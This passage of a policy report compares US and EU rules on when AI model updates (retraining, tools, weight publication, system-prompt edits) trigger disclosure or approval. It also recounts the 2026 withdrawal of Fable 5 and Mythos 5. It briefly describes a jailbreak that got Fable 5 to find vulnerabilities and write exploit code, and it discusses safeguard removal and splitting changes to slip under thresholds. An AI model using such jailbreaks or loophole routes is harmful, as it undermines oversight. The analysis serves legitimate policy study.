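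### Training, internal use and the plan for permanent rules

MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a commentary giving its author's personal views, welcomes the bill's requirement of disclosure before deployment but criticizes the bill for requiring none before training begins or before a company uses a system internally. Without this, the writer argues, the government can't know what abilities companies are creating until the public has access to them. In the second test update, for example, the developer could finish the extra cyber training and let only its own security team use the result. It would then have deployed nothing, so these steps alone would not trigger a duty to disclose.

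Disclosure would not be automatic, but the department could still ask for it. The duties to participate and to answer requests apply to every developer, including one that isn't deploying anything, and the definition of a developer includes a person "taking steps to initiate a training run". A company that refused to describe its internal model would face the daily fine. But officials would have to suspect that the model existed before they could ask about it. For a new model, the company might also argue that a half-finished training run hasn't yet passed the threshold of 10^26 operations, but that argument wouldn't help with an update to a model already past it.

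A partial reply is that the sponsors meant the bill to collect evidence first and settle permanent rules later. Its stated purpose is to give Congress empirical data for federal oversight. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would have to recommend a plan for a permanent framework, including standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and then update the plan at least once a year. The plan would also have to propose ways for regulation to keep up as systems improve, and a rule for model updates would most naturally go there. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The duties on developers have no end date of their own, but developers could not participate in the programme after it ended.

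The MIRI commentary accepts that a permanent framework would probably cover systems in development, but its author wants the programme to have the information from the start. The timetable supports this. If the department took the full 90 days to open the programme, its first recommendation would be based on at most about nine months of results. If officials saw each model only once, around the time of release, they would learn little about how later training changes a model and have poor evidence for an update rule. Asking for later versions as well would solve much of this problem and would not require amending the bill.

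The sponsors were still seeking a vote in September 2026. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that they told congressional leaders that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and cited recent break-ins by swarms of AI agents. House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a recess lasting until after the election. By then other senators had their own proposals, including the negotiators' draft that Stan described and a bill by Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

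### What the five test updates would trigger

The table covers a developer that has met all its duties under each text up to the change. Entries marked "stated" rest on the text's explicit wording, and the rest are inferences.

| Test update | 2023 framework | 2024 framework | S. 5616 | S. 2938 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Company tests the repair under its own programme and releases it | Notice first, if fine-tuning is a "training run"; new licence, if the result is a new model | New evaluation and notice, if the result is a new model | Company releases it, unless the department has asked to see new versions first |
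| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Company's own risk management decides | As for the repair; any licence test covers cyber safeguards (stated) | As for the repair; any review covers cyber risks (stated) | As for the repair |
| 3. Web access and code execution | Company's own risk management decides | Probably no new licence | Probably no new evaluation, because the model is the same | Perhaps a new "program", but no consent needed |
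| 4. Publication of the weights | No direct rule | Licence must allow open-source release (stated in outline) | Open-source release is deployment (stated); probably new evaluation and notice | Open-source release is deployment (stated); company may publish while it complies |
| 5. New system prompt | Company edits freely | Company edits freely, unless the prompt was one of the safeguards evaluated | Probably no new evaluation | Company edits freely; the department may ask to see the prompt |

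The jailbreak repair and the extra cyber training receive the same treatment in almost every column because both are further training of an existing model. A developer fixing a jailbreak would argue for the looser reading of S. 5616 to avoid delay, but that reading would also let it add the cyber skills without telling the office. None of the four texts has a materiality test that would distinguish the two updates.

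All of the updates except publication take place on the developer's own servers. Both bills probably count access to a model hosted there as deployment, because their definitions include "otherwise provide access" and a law that ignored hosted models would miss most of the frontier models that people use. But both definitions also require the access to be "outside the custody of the developer". A company might argue that a model on its own servers never leaves its custody, so that only selling or publishing the weights would count. A drafter could remove the doubt by naming hosted access.

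The bills may treat the addition of web access or code execution differently. S. 5616 applies to a "model", which these additions don't change, although the developer could be said to offer a new kind of access. S. 2938 applies to a "model, program, or tool", so the model together with its new software might be a new system. The developer could still release it without consent, but the department could request the "interface engine or other implementation" to see how the software worked.

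The most serious gap in S. 5616 concerns the publication of model weights. If the developer needn't wait for the review, it could send its notice, publish the weights the same week and learn three months later, when others already had copies, that the Under Secretary had prohibited deployment. The 2023 framework has no specific rule on publication, but it calls for export controls to limit transfers of advanced models to China, Russia and other adversaries. Anyone in those countries can download published weights, so a strict export rule might forbid publication altogether.

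Changes to the system prompt cause the least trouble, except when the prompt contains a safeguard that the licence depends on. Under the 2024 framework, a model gets its licence because it has "sufficient safeguards", and one of these might be a line in the prompt instructing it to refuse certain questions about pathogens. If the developer deleted that line, the model would lose a safeguard that the evaluators had counted, but no clause would require the developer to report the deletion.

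## Legal tests for when a change counts

The four Senate texts do not specify which changes create a new duty for developers. Other laws and bills contain materiality tests, though none of them is a licensing law. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which two House members introduced in July 2026, use such a test to decide when a company must publish a new report on its model. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have used one to distinguish a new model from a variant of an existing model. EU guidelines use one to decide when a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on duties of its own. Legislators could use any of these tests in a licensing law to decide which changes need the regulator's consent.

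The tests are based on how much computing power was used for a change, whether it affects how the company offers the model, or whether it affects what the model can do and how dangerous it is. Most of the laws combine these tests.

### Computing power added

Under a compute test, a change counts once the developer has used more than a set number of computing operations to make it. The developer applies the test, but an auditor could check the count against the company's records, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the change is.

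The simplest test adds the computation used in later training to that of the original run. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and later adds 3 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Neither run reaches 10^26 alone, but the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the later training makes the model a frontier model. SB 53's definitions, which Counsel Stack reproduces, count operations in almost the same way.

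A running total of this kind can identify a model only once, when the total crosses the threshold. The hypothetical model in the five test updates, at 1.5 × 10^26 operations, has already crossed it. For a model that the law already covers, a compute test needs a separate threshold for the compute used in the change itself.

The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), as recorded in AGORA, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning would have become its developer, with duties that included a written safety protocol and a yearly audit. The weakness of a fixed threshold is that it covers proportionally smaller changes as models grow. This threshold is 30 percent of the computing power used to train a model of 10^26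 operations, but only 3 percent for a model of 10^27. The bill would have let a state agency reset the threshold from 2027.

The EU's threshold rises with the compute used to train the original model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider, the EU's term for the party with the legal duties, if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. The second test update, the extra training in cyber skills, takes 2 × 10^25 operations. If a downstream firm carried it out, it would fall below the threshold of 5 × 10^25, a third of the original 1.5 × 10^26. The 3 × 10^25 operations added to the smaller model above would exceed that model's threshold of about 2.7 × 10^25, a third of 8 × 10^25. A downstream firm can therefore add the most training to the most powerful models without acquiring any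 duties.

A downstream firm often won't know how much computing power the original developer used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* indicates that the guidelines treat this case separately. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists fixed lines of a third of 10^23 operations for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25 for models with "systemic risk", the EU's class for the most capable ones. These lines probably apply when the original figure is unknown. If so, whether the cyber training counts could depend on what the firm knows. The training would be well below the line of 5 × 10^25 if the firm knew the original figure, but six times over the substitute line of about 3.3 × 10^24 if it didn't.

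The one-third test does not apply to the company that made the model. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the company's own later training, before or after release, is part of the same model's life cycle and "never" creates a new model. Throughout that life cycle, the company must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, continue to assess and reduce that risk. But if a licensing law borrowed this rule, one approval would cover everything the original developer later did to the model, including the cyber training.

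For downstream changes below the threshold, Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider remains responsible, even though the AI Act doesn't require the modifier to tell the provider anything. It advises providers to write reporting duties and audit rights into their contracts. A developer that has published its weights under a free licence is much less able to do that.

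The American texts mostly exclude small downstream modifiers. SB 53 applies to a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to train a frontier model, so it does not cover a firm that only briefly fine-tunes a published one. The FRONTIER Act's definition is less precise but probably has the same effect. S. 2938, by contrast, would treat anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system as a developer.

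A compute test would miss most of the changes in the five test updates. New tools, a new system prompt and the publication of weights use no training operations, and the test would also miss fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals with little compute. Compute thresholds also go out of date. According to SB 53's own findings, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), models behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who otherwise praises the bill, wants officials to be able to do both.

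### Changes in how the company offers the model

The FRONTIER Act has a second test for models that are already over the compute threshold. It defines a substantial modification as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. Its examples are enabling a new fine-tuning capability, releasing weights and adding a new feature. The definition would cover a company that began letting customers fine-tune a model on its servers. A compute test misses these kinds of changes.

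The bill defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Retraining fits this definition badly. A developer that put retrained weights behind the same chat window, on the same terms, could argue that it had changed the model but not how it was deployed.

There are two answers to that argument, but neither is conclusive. First, the passage on counting operations refers to "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification", and the word "other" implies that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are already substantial modifications. Second, a heavily retrained model might count as "new", which triggers the same report, though the bill doesn't define that word. A drafter could remove the problem by adding changes in weights or capabilities to the definition.

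SB 1047 took a broader approach and applied no significance test to most changes. Its "covered model derivative" category included unmodified copies, copies fine-tuned with compute below the threshold, copies with other post-training changes (such as added tool access or removed safeguards), and copies combined with other software. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model or derivative that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a weapon the model helped create. The same standard would have applied to every version, so developers would not have needed to classify each update. They would still have needed to judge the risk, and the state would usually have challenged that judgment only after release.

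The clause on fine-tuned copies left a gap because it covered only fine-tuning that cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the text excluded a copy whose safeguards someone had removed with a few hundred dollars' worth of training, unless the copy fell into another category, such as copies combined with other software.

### Changes in capability or risk

A test of capability or risk comes closest to what a safety regulator cares about. Such a test underlies the compute threshold in the EU guidelines. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, the core question is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third threshold is a rule of thumb for answering it. In principle, a small amount of training could have a large effect and still fall below the threshold. The Commission says it will look at individual cases,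 but a firm below the threshold will naturally assume that its change doesn't count.

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* ties its requirements more directly to capability. A covered company would publish documentation of its safety testing when it released a new model or added a "substantial and new capability" to an existing one. If the cyber training helps a model that could already find some software flaws find far more, the gain is substantial, but a company could claim that the capability isn't new.

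All tests of this type are hard to apply because the company has to evaluate the changed model before it knows whether the change counts. Fully evaluating every patch would cost more than complying with the reporting duty, so companies will use a shorter check for routine changes, and that check may miss something. If the evaluators don't try hard enough, they may also miss, for example, a gain in cyber skills, and the company will conclude in good faith that it has nothing to report.

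A change can also increase a model's risk without making it more capable. Publishing the weights does this, and deleting a safeguard from the system prompt has a similar effect. A law based on capability alone would cover neither change.

King suggests that the Commerce Department designate a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scores high enough on any of them as a frontier model, regardless of its compute. The department could use the same benchmarks for updates and count a rise of a set number of points as substantial. The company might still run the evaluation, but it would no longer choose the questions or the threshold.

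The table shows how each type of test, used alone, would treat the five test updates.

| Test update | Compute added | Change in how the model is offered | Change in capability or risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Jailbreak repair | Too small to count | Doesn't count | Doesn't count, unless the repair disturbs other behaviour |
| 2. Extra training in cyber skills | Counts only if the line is at or below 2 × 10^25 | Doesn't count on a literal reading | Counts, if the evaluation finds the gain |
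| 3. Web access and code execution | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts, if evaluators test the model with its tools |
| 4. Publication of the weights | Doesn't count | Counts | Counts as a change in risk, but not in capability |
| 5. New system prompt | Doesn't count | Rarely counts | Counts only if the edit weakens a safeguard |

No single column covers everything that matters. Combining the second and third would, but that would rely on two judgments that the company makes first.

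### Who applies the test in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act

California also leaves the test to the developer. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains SB 53's main duties, requires a transparency report before or at the release of a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase. Instead, a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a model is "substantially modified enough" to need a report.

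The developer must then follow its own framework and may not make materially false statements about doing so. But it can change the framework, including the part on modifications, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as a narrower successor to SB 1047 with a "light-touch approach" that sets no particular standards for these plans. A developer could lawfully adopt a very forgiving definition, and the main check would be that outsiders could read it and complain. The duties are now in force, and a state department must review the law's definitions every year, according to the National Law Review, so the missing definition could still be added.

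The FRONTIER Act leaves the company less freedom. It defines "substantial modification" and would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days from enactment to issue criteria for applying the definition. A "large" developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years, would describe its process for identifying substantial modifications in its framework. The framework would be due a year after enactment, about six months after the criteria if the Under Secretary met the deadline. The duty to publish reports would apply from enactment, so companies would have only the definition to guide them until the criteria were issued. Frontier developers below the "large" tier would also have to publish reports but would not need a framework.

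The company would have to publish the report "before, or concurrently with," deployment, with no waiting period. The report would describe the modification, each assessment of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much the company had used outside assessors. A violation could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

A company that decided a change was not substantial would not have to publish anything, and no clause requires it to report that decision. An outside auditor would check once a year whether a large developer had complied with its framework, which includes the process for classifying changes. The auditor might therefore find a careless classification, though possibly many months after the release. The auditor would have less to object to if the company had faithfully followed a bad process, although the Under Secretary could set minimum requirements for the process by regulation.

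### What the independent verifiers do with an update

The FRONTIER Act would put the largest companies under closer supervision by independent verification organizations (IVOs), which are private assessors licensed by the government. A "very large" developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. It would have to retain an IVO to judge whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable. The bill treats that risk as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh it. King points out that a developer would have to meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, so a research company with almost no revenue could spend far more than $10 billion and still avoid IVO review.

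The IVO would decide how often to report, but at least once every six months, and would send each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company would have 14 days to describe what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The IVO would then have seven days to give its opinion of that response. Within 30 days of receiving the original assessment, the company would send the government its own report, along with the IVO's opinion.

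This procedure does not include approval of individual updates. The company could release an update before, during or after an assessment, and an unfavourable opinion would not suspend the release. The bill also does not clearly penalize a company for rejecting a recommended correction. Its fines are for violations such as failing to retain an IVO, refusing access or not responding. The Under Secretary would have to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action". Those rules might add a penalty for rejecting corrections, but the phrase could equally refer to corrections by the IVOs. An IVO would have less power over an update than the company engineers who approve aircraft changes on the aviation regulator's behalf.

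An update could still prompt an assessment between the regular reports. The Under Secretary could order one at any time to monitor a significant change in risk, including after a substantial modification to a very large developer's "model, system, or operations". The IVO would also have to file a supplemental report if it concluded that new information, unexpected abilities or "material changes" to a model meant its earlier favourable finding no longer held. The seven-day deadline would run from that conclusion, not from the update's release, so a report filed more than two months after the release could still be on time.

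A lot would therefore depend on how soon the IVO heard about changes. The company would have to provide records and access on request, but the bill doesn't require it to tell the IVO about each update. The IVO would have a strong reason to ask, because the Under Secretary could revoke its licence if models it had verified turned out not to meet the standard. This wouldn't apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the company failed to make. An IVO would probably want a contract that required the company to send it a log of every change.

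### What happens to updates when the government suspends a model

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the Commerce Secretary could stop a release. The Secretary would have to find that developing, deploying or internally using a model presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model would materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days based on a preliminary view of the evidence. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding.

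Unless it provided otherwise, a suspension order would also apply to any model made by modifying the suspended model's weights, whether by fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or merging it with another model. It would also cover later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. There is no materiality test, so a company couldn't escape an order by making a few changes and renaming the model.

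Under the same rule, a repaired model would count as a modified model, so the order would still bind a company that had fixed the dangerous behaviour. The company could ask the Secretary to lift the order, and the Secretary would have to decide within 14 days. This is the only part of the bill that makes an update wait for the government's consent, and the deadline is much shorter than the 90 days that S. 5616 allows for a review. The order would also have to state the conditions for lifting it and any correction that would remove the danger. A licensing law could reasonably use this arrangement for urgent repairs, because the developer would know what the official was going to check.

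An order could also restrict a model only when specified safeguards were absent. If one of those safeguards were a line in the system prompt, deleting that line would breach the order. Penalties could reach $10 million a day, and wilful violations could bring up to ten years in prison.

### Splitting a large change into small ones

A company can try to stay below a materiality line by dividing one change into several. Suppose a downstream firm in the EU wants to add 6 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations. Doing this in one round would exceed the line of 5 × 10^25, but three rounds of 2 × 10^25 would each fall below it. Orrick notes that the guidelines don't specify whether such rounds are counted together. Its lawyers advise firms to keep a running total anyway, because the AI Act elsewhere refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation.

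SB 1047 had the same uncertainty. Two rounds of 1.6 × 10^25 operations would have passed its threshold of 3 × 10^25 together but not separately, and the definition doesn't mention adding them. The consequence would have been milder because the model would generally have remained a derivative, which the developer still could not release if the risk was unreasonable. The running totals in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act prevent splitting only below 10^26 operations.

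Tests based on words such as "significant" can miss a large change just as easily if it is split into small ones. A developer might add web search in March, code execution in April and access to users' email in May, and describe each as a modest improvement. Or a model's score on a test of cyberattack skills might rise by two points every fortnight. Each rise would be easy to dismiss, but together they would add up to 52 points in a year. The developer may not be trying to evade the rules, since one that trains its model continuously will normally produce a sequence like this.

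The natural remedy is to compare each version with the last properly assessed version, rather than with the one just before it. The Under Secretary could write this into the FRONTIER Act's criteria. The bill already has a similar rule for IVOs, which would have to report when a previous assessment was no longer valid, whether because of one large change or many small ones.

Cumulative counting also counts harmless changes. If a developer ran 25 routine rounds of 2 × 10^24 operations, the total would be exactly 5 × 10^25, and the next patch would exceed a one-third threshold even if it only corrected spelling errors. Regular reassessment would solve much of this problem by resetting the count, but a regulator would have to choose how long changes may accumulate. The FRONTIER Act's six-month period is long for a model that improves every two weeks.

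### The rewrite reported in November 2026

The bill's text is still changing. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, had hoped for a committee hearing in November. That month, Politico reported that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was reworking the bill and that he had not agreed to the changes. According to Lau and colleagues, who summarize the Politico report, her version would expand incident reporting and override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also impose disclosure and audit duties on companies over recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help develop their successors and people do little of the work.

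The change on state law directly affects materiality tests. The July text would override state rules on frontier AI transparency, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53 among them. The federal definition of substantial modification would then replace the tests companies have written for themselves in California. Under the rewrite, a state could keep or adopt a stricter definition, so a developer might have to report an update in one state even if it didn't count as a substantial modification under federal law.

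The reported changes do not redefine substantial modification or let IVOs clear updates. The duties on recursive self-improvement could still matter a great deal for how updates are classified and cleared. If AI systems did most of the work of retraining a model, a company might produce updates faster than its staff could classify them, and auditing the retraining process might be more useful than ruling on each update.

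### The five test updates under the FRONTIER Act

Assume that the July text is in force, the Under Secretary has issued the criteria, and the developer is very large, so that every duty applies.

The company could release the jailbreak repair at once. The repair uses few operations, doesn't change how the company offers the model, and would not normally require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company worried about the word "other" in the compute definition might publish a short report anyway, which would not delay the repair. But if the Secretary had suspended the model because of the jailbreak, the company would need the order lifted before it could offer the repaired version.

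The extra cyber training is the hardest case and the one where a mistake could be most serious. The added operations don't change the model's status, because it was already a frontier model. The better reading is that the developer must publish a report, because the bill treats help with cyber weapons as a source of catastrophic risk and a large gain in that skill plainly calls for an assessment. The developer could still claim that it deploys the model exactly as before. Even if it must report, it could release the update on the day it published the report. If it kept the retrained model for its own staff, it would not have to publish a report. It would still have to send the Under Secretary a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and the IVO's review would cover internal use as well.

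Web access and code execution are new features, and adding a new feature is one of the bill's examples of a substantial modification. Whether the change needs a risk assessment depends on how significant it is. A model that had no tools and can now run programs on its own almost certainly needs one. If the same developer later added a calculator, it could reasonably decide that no assessment was needed.

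Publishing the weights is another of the bill's examples, so the company would have to report it. But the company could file the report on the day it published the weights, too late for an official to act on it. The Secretary could suspend the release beforehand only if they knew it was coming and had evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order issued afterwards would bind the developer, its affiliates and people who knowingly acted in concert with them, but not an unconnected person who had downloaded the file.

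Most edits to the system prompt would have no legal consequence. An edit that removed a safeguard might count as a significant change in deployment, particularly if the developer had relied on that safeguard in its last risk assessment. The statute is unclear on this point, so the answer would depend on the Under Secretary's criteria and the developer's own process. A developer could make such cases much easier to decide by listing in its framework the lines of the prompt on which the assessment depends, so that engineers would know to ask before deleting one.

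## Advance notice, government access and waiting periods

Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could report an update on the day of its release, too late for officials to act. Requiring advance notice would give officials more time, but what they could do with it would depend on their other powers.

Notice and approval rules differ most when the regulator does nothing. In that case, a company can release its update under a notice rule but not under an approval rule. If a notice rule includes a waiting period, the company files notice, waits for perhaps 30 days, and can then release the update unless the government has lawfully stopped it.

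A waiting period becomes an approval requirement if the government can keep extending it. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger generally notify the government and wait 30 days, and officials can extend the wait by demanding more documents. If an AI regulator could restart the waiting period with every new question, a developer would in practice have to wait until the regulator was satisfied. To avoid this, legislators could limit the number of extensions or require a judge's approval for each one.

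A request with no legal force can have the same effect as a binding one if the company fears the consequences of refusing. This became a practical question in the United States in the summer of 2026.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on June 2, 2026. It gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The Director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model under development qualifies, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", organizations that would get the model early.

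The access would last for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners". The public release might come much later, and the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases, though summaries often shorten the timing to 30 days before release. The 30 days are a maximum period of access, not a minimum delay, so a developer that offered two days would still be within the framework as the order describes it. The order gives officials no power to object to a release.

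The order has no rule for updates. A retrained version of a released model could count as a model "under development". Because the threshold depends on cyber capabilities, the extra training in the second test update could turn an ordinary model into a covered one. The test for coverage is classified, so the developer might have to ask the government whether the new version is covered. If the original model was already covered, the order does not specify whether the new version is a separate model with its own 30-day period.

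The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing begins "Nothing in this section", so it applies only to the framework. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. The two share one underlying model, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for cyberdefence.

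On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

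Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which requires one company to get an export licence for a particular item and takes effect without public rulemaking. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductor exports to China, according to Just Security. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, later told a House committee that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to.

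The letter cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, and a statute on emerging technology, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1). The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either provision supports the letter. The regulation concerns users from a defined set of countries, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. Export law can treat the release of technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, but someone who types a question into Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights or source code. The export rules have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope.

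Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority more plausible. Export control rules define "technology" to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, which might cover a model's answers about cyberattacks. But he adds that export controls had not traditionally applied to remote access, which is why the House passed a bill in January to extend them. A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23.

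The factual dispute was over a jailbreak that Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including its Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that recalling models over such narrow findings would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

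Commerce relaxed the order in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick let organizations listed in an annex use Mythos 5 without a licence, citing "appropriate safeguards", according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Fable 5 stayed restricted and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the terms. On June 30, he withdrew the licence requirement for both models.

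Before the withdrawal, Anthropic had trained a better safety classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous requests. It stopped the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found them extraordinarily strong.

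This is the closest real case to the first test update, the jailbreak repair. Nobody could use Fable 5 while officials considered the repair, so nobody could exploit its vulnerability. A rule that only delayed updates would have left the vulnerable version on sale.

The episode also suggests that the government was judging the safeguards and the customers as well as the weights. Officials treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently although they share an underlying model, and they lifted the controls after a change to a classifier that runs alongside the model. This is much closer to approving the model as it is offered to customers than to approving its weights alone.

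### What Anthropic promised about later changes

Lutnick's letter of June 30 was based on three commitments by Anthropic. According to DW, the company agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and "future models", and report malicious activity. Commerce could reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter contains no criteria for reimposing the requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

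Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. It would give government partners early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier in areas relevant to national security", and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it built in response, so that the government could test them independently.

These promises, which combine a materiality test with a notification duty, come closer to an update rule than anything in the executive order. The test has a gap because it compares a model with the frontier rather than with its own previous version. Anthropic could greatly improve the cyber skills of a cheaper model without advancing the frontier, and its promise of early access would not cover that update. For a jailbreak repair, Anthropic promised to share the new safeguard but did not promise to wait for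 the results of the government's tests.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Mythos 5 partly returned. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities. At the government's request, OpenAI was starting with a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that there were about 20 partners. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default" but called it the strongest path to a broad release within weeks.

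The company cited no order or statute, and the framework under the executive order did not exist yet, so formally it could have refused. But it had just seen Commerce take a competitor's best models off the market. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when he told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order.

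On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI released the models broadly the next day (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), ending a 13-day wait.

No public document appears to record what the government cleared. OpenAI had said it would use the preview to reduce unnecessary blocks and improve how its safeguards handle context, so the version it released in July may well have differed from the one officials saw in June. Outsiders cannot tell whether the clearance covered those changes or would cover later ones.

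| Date in 2026 | Government action | Legal basis | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Order for a framework of early access | Executive order, which puts no duty on companies | Yes |
| June 12 | Licence requirement for foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Export control law, in a disputed application | Only by risking penalties or winning in court |
| June 26 | Licence-free access to Mythos 5 for listed organizations | The same export powers | Not applicable |
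| June 26 | Request to limit the GPT-5.6 preview | None cited by OpenAI | On paper |
| June 30 | Withdrawal of the licence requirement | The same export powers, with a right to reimpose | Not applicable |
| July 8 | Reported clearance of GPT-5.6 | None made public | On paper |

### Whether later versions went through the same process

It is unclear whether the government reviewed Anthropic's Fable 5.1, released in September, or OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol before release. The administration has not published its framework, so there is no public rule from which to infer the answer. Version numbers are little help, because a company can call a major retraining "5.1" or give a light revision a new name.

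Anthropic's September release shows how awkward the classification would be. One update included new models, new safeguards, changes to the company's cybersecurity interventions and lower costs, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A regulator who reviewed only new models would have had to separate them from safeguards released the same day that affected how dangerous the models were.

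The June 12 letter would have worked poorly as a standing rule for later versions. It identified the two models by name, so on a literal reading a renamed successor needed no licence. But Commerce could have sent another letter, and that possibility probably influenced companies more than the wording of the first one.

### Licensing without rules, or a quick voluntary scheme

Critics from different political camps have called the result a licensing system. Lee (2026) used the label in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* while GPT-5.6 was still waiting for clearance. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration now decides what standards models must meet, who gets early access and when the public may use them, without explicit authority from Congress. It particularly worries that officials could show favouritism by accepting one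 political party as a trusted partner and rejecting the other, or by holding back one company's model while letting a competitor's through.

The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the more basic objection that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, such as crates with serial numbers. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at Kessler's hearing that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies.

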